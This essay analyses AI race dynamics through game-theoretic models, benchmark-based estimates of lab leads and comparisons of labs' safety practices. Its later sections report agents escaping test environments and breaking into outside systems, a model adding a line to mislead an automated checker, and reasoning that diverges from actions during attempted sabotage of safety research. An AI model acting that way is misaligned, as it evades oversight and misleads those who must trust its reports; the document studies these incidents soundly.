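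Most real disagreements about AI risk are less extreme than this. A lab that underrates the danger without dismissing it would still use its whole lead for safety work in this model, but only because the work has no downside there except delay. If precautions also cost money, the lab will stop paying for them once it thinks the remaining danger is too small to justify the expense, and the more it underrates the danger, the sooner it will stop.

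### Luck and secrecy

The most capable team doesn't always win a research race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the Oxford model. It is about two states competing for a powerful military technology, but the structure is the same. The side with the higher score is more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. If one side's score is 0.3 higher, it wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 82% at 5, and almost always at 20. At very high decisiveness, the paper's results match *D*/*e*. If luck is added to the extension to unequal enmity and then reduced toward zero, the leader's safety again comes out as *D* divided by the follower's enmity.

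The race is usually safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because cutting corners then improves the odds only slightly and neither side will risk much for it. As luck matters less, a small advantage in speed improves the odds more, so both sides take greater risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology gets closer, and they illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. American spending rose enormously, and the government went ahead with the first test in 1945 although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.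 If AI follows the same course, the pressure to cut corners will be greatest near the end, which is also when the leading lab would have to stop under Plan C.

Whether secrecy is safer than openness also depends on how much luck affects the race. When two sides learn each other's capabilities, they may relax if they are far apart or start cutting corners if they are close. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The researchers cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case where secrecy did harm. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This case shows that secrecy can cause a dangerous rush, but one could pick other cases to make the opposite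 point.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' first model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's technology cause one too, the overall risk rose, partly because there was a second source of danger and partly because both sides took fewer precautions. Each side benefits less from its own precautions when the other could cause a disaster anyway. A careful leader that expects a careless lab to arrive soon after it may therefore feel less reason to be careful.

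They also considered rivals that differ in how much they worry about disaster, such as democracies and autocracies. A democracy facing an autocracy that is less worried about disaster chooses a lower level of safety than it would against another democracy. This agrees with the table above, where the careful leader falls to 0.3 when its rival sees no danger.

All of this assumes that a bigger lead is safer, which may not always be true. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time in which each side can use a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. If the sides are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower holds back unless it catches up. But a more hostile follower that is fairly capable will gamble on an unsafe version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it draws level.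 In the Oxford model, a follower gives up because it can see that gambling isn't worth the risk. When luck gives it a real chance of winning, it may gamble, and the leader's advantage then contributes to the danger.

### Testing the race on people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a race like this for points. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each person played a company competing against one other company, and in every round chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively.

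The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points but could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe. The researchers set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a 60% maximum, a company that won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind kept its points no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

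The results supported none of the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict how they raced. Unsafe play was apparently more common in the races with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

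They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version that left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory, since they found them in the data after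 their registered predictions had failed, and don't establish cause and effect.

The stakes also differed from those in an AI race. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and only if that player won. A player who was behind had nothing to lose by taking risks unless they caught up, and even then they could lose only the points they had earned in the game. A lab that takes risks with powerful AI endangers everyone, including its own staff. So the experiment offers some support for the idea that reckless behavior spreads between rivals, but rather little for the idea that a lead makes people careful.

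In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. A model could also recall the rules well but track the state of the race poorly, so it is hard to tell how much the models' choices reflected strategy.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the prospect of a terrible catastrophe may not frighten both sides into waiting. The model, which first appeared in December 2025, has two players who can each deploy a very powerful AI. Whoever deploys first gets the whole prize and pays the cost of deployment. If the AI turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

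Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. The two options are worth:

- **Deploying first:** 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- **Letting the rival deploy:** −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Both outcomes are terrible, and both players would be better off if nobody deployed. But each player prefers deploying to letting the other deploy, by a margin of 70. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the values to −1,930 and −2,000, but the margin is still 70. The harm from the catastrophe is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out.

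Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising the top and leaving the bottom unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market for AI is big enough, firms similarly race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest's effect on the incentive to race from the effects of labs' impatience and their disregard for the harm they may do to others.

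Tan's argument depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once, and just as unsafely. That may be true of a very close race, but not when one lab has a long lead. If the rival can't deploy for another year, the leader loses nothing for now by waiting, and 0 is much better than −130. Tan also says that if reliable monitoring shows a rival is a long way from deploying, the leader can go back to weighing the danger of its own system and hold off until it is safer. So even in this very pessimistic model, a lead allows caution, provided that the leader knows it has one and cares about the catastrophe.

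But the monitoring may also show the follower that the leader is about to finish, and the follower may then launch an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race but could set off a sprint at the end, unless the winner had agreed to share the prize.

The model implies, uncomfortably, that a lab has more reason to deploy first if it considers itself more careful than its rival. Suppose one player believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%. Letting the rival deploy is then worth −300 instead of −200, so the margin in favor of deploying first grows from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". With unequal odds, the cost of catastrophe no longer cancels out, so the worse a player thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to deploy first.

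If a lab is right that its own AI is less likely to cause a disaster than its rival's, deploying first is safer than letting the rival do it. But both labs can believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. A lab that believes this would also be reluctant to use its lead to work on safety if it wasn't sure how long the lead was, because it would think losing the race was especially dangerous.

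Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about two states racing to build superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assume that a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and that a state that pauses to focus on safety has none. Because a state's choice changes the chance of catastrophe, its decision depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. If both states think it would be bad enough, each prefers to pause. If they care less about it and are nearly level, both race.

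When one state is well ahead, the same model can produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a similar pattern between two firms. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up with its technology. The follower never slows down.

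## How large are leads, and can one become permanent?

In the race models, the modeler chooses the gap between leader and follower. Real labs have to estimate it, and a lab that overestimates its lead could pause for too long and lose it. Outsiders can compare test scores or measure how long a rival took to match an earlier result. Both methods miss AI systems that a lab has built but not released, and those systems could change how long the leader can pause without losing its lead.

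### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary. As Globaia, a site that charts the scores, explains, Epoch fixes two reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, and a score is informative only when compared with another model's. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. A gap in points therefore converts into time like this:

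months = points ÷ 14 × 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score on the index as 174, against a previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that five-point lead is worth 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12). OpenAI closed the gap eight days later, on November 17, by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index.

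OpenAI can't have done four months of work in that time, so it must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished when Fable 5.2 appeared. The 4.3 months therefore applied to OpenAI's public product, not to the models it was still developing.

| Comparison | Gap in ECI points | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, before November 9 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, November 9 | 5 | 4.3 |
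| Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Best closed models over best downloadable ones, average for early 2026 | 8 | 6.9 |

The scores are also uncertain. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, which is three points, or 2.6 months of progress, below Epoch's later figure for the same model. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models and tests. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, released in June, ran from 159.3 to 165.8, or five and a half months of progress. Epoch can be more certain about which of two models is better than about how much better it is. For example, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, though it was only two points ahead in Lee's comparison.

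A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and strongest in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 points below Fable 5.2's, although the two tied on the index.

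The ability to do AI research matters most for predicting who will build powerful AI first, and software engineering is a large part of that ability. So Anthropic may have kept a real lead after November 17 even though the index showed almost none. There is no agreed way to convert 17 points on Hong's grading scale into a lead in months.

### Waiting for a rival to catch up

Counting the days until a rival matches a result avoids converting score gaps into months, but it only works in hindsight. Epoch's dated scores can be used to compare the two methods. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6, when Anthropic's best public model had scored 155.0. That 3.6-point gap converts to 3.1 months. Anthropic first passed 158.6 with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 3.2 months later.

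The agreement didn't last. On April 23, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Anthropic's best public model scored 155.9, a gap equivalent to five months. Fable 5 passed OpenAI's score too, only 47 days later. But Anthropic was already sharing Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations that April. It had kept the model from general release because of a jump in its hacking ability. The public scores therefore showed Anthropic five months behind when it may have been level or ahead.

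Since reasoning models appeared, OpenAI has held the top score most of the time, but its rivals have rarely been far behind. Google held the record for 16 days in March 2025 and for 23 days starting that November. By August 2026 Google seemed to have fallen back, since its best new model scored 157.1, a level OpenAI had passed more than five months earlier. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which uses a different index, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 in November 2026, above GPT-6 Astra at about 57. GPT-6.2 Astra then overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, while Fable 5.2 stayed first.

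### The gap to models anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify a copy. The gap between the best of these open models and the best closed ones shows roughly how long an ability takes to spread beyond any company's control. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.

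On the yearly trend, 8 points would equal 6.9 months instead of four. Part of the difference may come from when the lag is measured, because an open model's lag is shortest on the day it matches an old record and grows until the next open release.

The choice of test matters at least as much. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, came out on June 16, 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis' index, matched it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which put it 3.4 months behind. On Epoch's index, a closed model had first passed GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 almost seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so the longer figures are probably more accurate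 for abilities that developers haven't prepared their models for.

A careful lab that wants to pause therefore has to consider its lead over both closed labs and downloadable models. Even if every major closed lab agreed to pause with it, downloadable models would catch up some months later unless their developers paused too.

### How much could Anthropic spend?

CA23 estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead it can use up, which fits the events of November fairly well. The estimate is a judgment about the current situation rather than a measurement, and the best public evidence for it is OpenAI's quick response to Fable 5.2. Greenblatt's figure of three months, which he thought was optimistic for Anthropic, would have looked more plausible on November 10 than on November 18.

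Both figures could be too high or too low, because outsiders don't know what either company is training. Anthropic may have something much better than Fable 5.2 in its data centers, and so may OpenAI. Neither lab knows what the other is training either, which makes it almost impossible to plan a pause to the week. A lab that believes it has a 30-day lead and wants to be safe might pause for 15 days.

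### Why leads shrink

Once a lab shows that a method works, others can look for it knowing that it exists. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, without publishing its training method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored 139.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 135.8 for o1-preview.

People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including what failed, which labs seldom publish. Anthropic's founders learned how to train large models while working at OpenAI. Rivals can also learn from a released model by training their own models to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation. This closes part of the gap at a fraction of the cost, and every release by the leader gives rivals better answers to train on.

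Theft is even faster, although a thief who copies the weights doesn't get the staff and equipment needed to build the next model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any country's AI advantage short-lived. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a company, which has to defend itself against governments.

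Rivals can also outspend the leader. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If that pace had always held, half of all AI computing capacity would be less than nine months old. The lab with the most chips today could lose that position within a year to a company that placed larger orders. In a single quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in the custom AI chips it produces for Google.

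### Why leads grow

The same facts can favor the leader. The leader may place the larger orders, since the best model brings in money that buys chips. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that covers open models, observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even as open ones improve, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. American labs also have an advantage over Chinese rivals, because the United States has 72% of the world's computing power, by Bogaart and colleagues' count, while China has received about 10%.

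A lab can protect its lead by keeping its best model internal. Rivals then can't distill the model and may not know it exists, while the lab's own researchers can still use it. But the lab loses the revenue from selling that model, and may lose customers to rivals that sell their best models.

Many people expect leads to grow because a small advantage might compound through recursive self-improvement. Whether the advantage compounds depends on what the rival gets when it reaches the same point.

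Suppose one unit of progress is a month of research at today's pace. The leader is three units ahead and the rival completes one unit a month, so the lead is three months. The leader now builds a model that raises its own pace to 1.5 units a month. After a year the leader has added 18 units and the rival 12, and the gap is 3 + 18 − 12 = 9 units. The rival would need nine months to cover that, so the lead has tripled.

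But the rival in this example works at the old pace for the whole year, even after it has built a model as good as the one that sped up the leader. Suppose instead that the rival gets the same boost once its model is that good. It reaches the leader's starting level after three months, by which time the leader has added 4.5 units. The rival now also completes 1.5 units a month, so it needs 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3 months to reach the level the leader has at that point, which means the lead is still three months.

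The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If two labs follow the same curve three months apart, they stay three months apart however steep the curve becomes. The difference in ability does grow, from 3 units to 4.5 in this example, and it would grow much more if progress kept accelerating. Recursive self-improvement lengthens the lead in months only if the leader has something the rival will still lack when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or a method that hasn't leaked.

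In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI looked more like two labs following the same trend. Epoch's trend line, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, predicted a score of about 168 for the middle of that month. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was about five months ahead of the trend and close to the top of the range Epoch had considered likely. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but caution that this is one data point. If something did speed Anthropic up, OpenAI apparently had it too, since it caught up in just over a week.

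Limited computing power can stop a lead from growing even when the rival gets no boost. In the case where only the leader speeds up, its AI researchers come up with experiments faster than its chips can run them. After six months every chip is busy, so more ideas no longer speed up progress, and the leader's pace falls back to one unit a month. The gap is then 3 + 9 − 6 = 6 units, and the lead stays at six months instead of reaching nine.

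The lead could even shrink. If the rival has bought more chips and now completes 1.25 units a month, it adds 7.5 units in the next six months while the leader adds 6. The gap falls to 4.5 units, which the rival can cover in 3.6 months. People who expect leads to grow explosively generally think better ideas can substitute for chips, while people who doubt it think most ideas in AI are worth little until someone has tested them in experiments.

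### Can a lead become decisive?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let a project dominate the world if it chose to. A lab might have such an advantage and never use it, or not realize it had one. At that point the lead could become permanent, because the lab could stop everyone else from catching up.

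In Bostrom's view, whether a lead becomes decisive depends largely on how long it takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence, compared with how far behind the next project is. If the transition takes one month and the rival is three months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes two years, three months is only an eighth of that time, and both labs will have similar systems for most of the transition. A lead can therefore become decisive without getting longer if progress becomes fast enough, which makes the case of two labs on the same curve less reassuring than it first appears.

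Rendall and colleagues discuss what such an advantage might give a state. Superintelligence could help a country find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defense that stops every missile, and either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. AI systems can also copy themselves, so a state with a few superhuman strategists or engineers could soon have many.

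They also report reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Procurement and production also take time, however good the design and whoever drew it up. History offers some support for these doubts. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 to 1949, and it did not come to rule the world, though it had few bombs at first and may also have chosen not to try.

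A company would have a harder time dominating the world than a state would. It has no army, and its data centers depend on the local power grid and sit on some government's territory, where officials can enter with a court order. A lab would have to win over its own government, deceive it, or move faster than it could react. But a company can conceal a new model more easily than a country can conceal a new army, and officials who rely on the lab's own tests may not know what to look for.

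Leads between the top labs are weeks to a few months, so a single company seems unlikely to gain a decisive advantage unless progress to superintelligence is very fast. Public scores can't rule it out, because the model that gave a lab that advantage would probably be one that nobody outside the lab had tested.

A longer lead gives a lab more time for safety research, but it also concentrates more power in that lab. If AI assistance sped up alignment work tenfold, the made-up figure used earlier, an eight-day pause would yield 80 days of research at today's pace, which is little help if the problem needs years. A nine-month pause would yield seven and a half years. But a lab far enough ahead to pause for nine months would have systems that no competitor could match and few outsiders could evaluate, and if progress were fast, it might be close to a decisive advantage when it paused. A lead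 long enough to make Plan C worth trying would therefore also leave everyone else depending on that lab's intentions and on whether it had stayed cautious during the race.

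## Do the leading labs differ in caution, and does caution last?

If a long lead leaves everyone depending on the winner's caution, people need a way to tell a careful lab from a careless one before the race is over. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are usually considered the most likely to win, followed by Meta and xAI. Outsiders can't watch these labs train their models, but they can look at what each lab publishes, whom it allows to test its models, and what it has given up for safety.

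### What expert reviewers think

The most systematic comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gave them public documents about each company and survey answers from the companies that chose to respond. Each expert graded against an absolute standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0.

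| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
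| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic scored highest, but only 0.38 points above OpenAI, roughly the difference between a C+ and a B-. It was two full letter grades ahead of xAI. So how much worse it would be if a less cautious lab reached powerful AI first depends heavily on which lab it is. OpenAI was Anthropic's closest rival in ability in November 2026, and on these scores it is also the closest in caution.

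The experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ for existential safety, the area that bears most directly on loss of control. They called the whole industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". Most of Anthropic's advantage comes from how it governs itself, how it handles the harms its products already cause, and how much it tells the public.

The reviewers worked mainly from documents, so a lab would score badly if it kept quiet about excellent safety work and well if it had good policies that its engineers ignored. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a difference of 0.38 points is large compared with the disagreements among the seven reviewers. Some of the reviewers have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, which may explain why no lab got an A but doesn't explain why some labs scored higher than others.

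The lower scores are easier to interpret because some of them reflect missing safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure there for changing a release decision when a model crosses a danger threshold. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

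CA23 criticizes Anthropic's strategy as deeply flawed but still describes its models as "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning that they misbehave less in ordinary use. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, especially since it comes from a critic, but it may not carry over to systems much more capable than today's.

### Outside testers and self-assessment

The reviewers gave both OpenAI and Anthropic a C+ in risk assessment but put OpenAI slightly ahead because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports on its models, and its scaling policy includes rules for outside review of those reports. Mowshowitz notes in a post about Anthropic that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had questioned a risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

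Whether a lab has an outside auditor will soon be a poor measure of its caution. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. After that, it will matter more how much the auditors can see and whether a lab listens to them.

For now, the labs make the important judgments about their own models, and some of those judgments are very close. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was below this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic's technical staff had reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company argued that progress speeds up by much less than productivity does.

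To write that argument as a formula, suppose that when productivity rises by a factor of *p*, progress speeds up by a factor of *p* to the power *ε*, where *ε* is between 0 and 1. If *p* = 4 and *ε* = 0.5, the pace of progress doubles, because the square root of 4 is 2. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore right only if *ε* is below 0.5, and published estimates run from about 0.2 to 0.7. With *p* still at 4, the speed-up would be 1.5 times if *ε* were 0.3 and 2.6 times if it were 0.7.

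So Anthropic had to decide a question that could have gone either way, and it had a commercial interest in the answer. But outsiders can check its reasoning only because it published the figures.

### Products held back

Delaying a product costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a policy document. Amodei gave the clearest example from Anthropic's history in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic had its first version of Claude ready shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back for about six months. Amodei said the company wasn't sure how safe the technology was, or whether it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT started the race anyway and won the public's attention.

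Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a more recent example, but OpenAI has now done something similar. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

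A model like that would also have been a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra didn't come out until mid-November, in a race where the leaders are often only weeks apart. OpenAI was cautious in the sense of being willing to accept delay.

Some of the other restrictions in 2026 aren't evidence of how cautious the labs are, because the United States government requested them and a careless lab would have had to do much the same. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government asked it to (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities.

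### When the careful lab has accidents too

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from test environments that their developers had thought were secure, and broke into outside companies' systems (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Meta and Google later confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. Such incidents have therefore occurred at four of the five labs.

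These incidents can't be used to rank the labs. A lab that runs many demanding tests has more chances for one to go wrong, and a lab that doesn't examine its records afterwards may never find out that one did. The reviewers for the safety index found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, so an absence of reported incidents there would be weak evidence of caution.

The labs' responses to the breach are more informative. Altman said it was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said the pause covered parts of the company's frontier development. Few labs have voluntarily paused in this way, although OpenAI did so only after a serious accident.

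Anthropic's response was mixed. It first wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. In a September assessment, it publicly corrected this more reassuring account and judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

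Senior researchers at the two labs, both of which accept some delay, also voice similar concerns about alignment. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

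### An error nobody noticed

A lab's competence can fail even when its intentions are good. The clearest example comes from how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful, but this works only if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the software that scores the model's work during training. Otherwise, the model may learn to write reassuring reasoning whatever it actually does.

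When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it disclosed that the scoring software had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers had warned about this problem for years, but Anthropic, the lab with the best safety rating, did not notice it until it had affected all three models.

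One test shows why the error matters. Mythos Preview was told to edit a document without using macros, which are small programs that automate the work. It used them anyway and added a line to its code that read "No_macro_used=True". The line did nothing except perhaps mislead an automatic checker. The model's chain of thought never mentioned a checker or a grade, and the training error had affected tasks of this kind. Researchers found signs of what was going on by using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, but Anthropic doesn't run that tool on models in everyday use.

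The damage the error did is harder to judge. In another test, Anthropic started models partway through an attempt to undermine AI safety research. When Mythos Preview carried on with the attempt, its reasoning failed to match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. All three models had the error, so something else about Mythos Preview, possibly just its greater ability, must have contributed to the difference.

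Nobody at Anthropic chose to take this risk, and a willingness to delay the model would not have helped, because nobody knew of a reason to delay it. A lab that can miss a known error three times could also miss the point at which Plan C requires it to stop. Other labs may have made the same mistake without finding or disclosing it, so the episode is better evidence that careful work is hard than that Anthropic is worse at it than its rivals.

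### A promise with new conditions

A lab's caution may also change as it grows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to look for such changes, because the company has put its promises in writing since September 2023 and revised them several times.

When Anthropic revised the policy in May 2025, it described the first version as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without protections that kept the risk below an acceptable level. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, which required stricter security and safeguards as models became more dangerous. If a new model was ready before its protections were, Anthropic had to hold it back. The commitment didn't depend on what any other company did, and it remained in the second version, in October 2024, and in the May 2025 revision.

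Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and ended an earlier safety pledge. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which cites a report in TIME, Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only under certain conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one.

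| | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (from February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If protections aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only under certain conditions |
| Does it depend on rivals? | No | Yes |
| Main way of showing that risk is low | Meeting the standard for the model's safety level | Published risk reports, some with outside review |
| Plans for future protections | Standards set in advance for each level | A published safety roadmap |

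Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to TIME, saying it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reported the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus about risk that Anthropic had hoped for. The company also argued against pausing alone, an argument that is still in its policy.

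Anthropic could always revise its commitments under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it had warned in them that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises a company won't keep. GovAI also values the new risk reports and roadmap, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. By Mowshowitz's account, the old policy got Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and led OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that later became part of state laws in California and New York.

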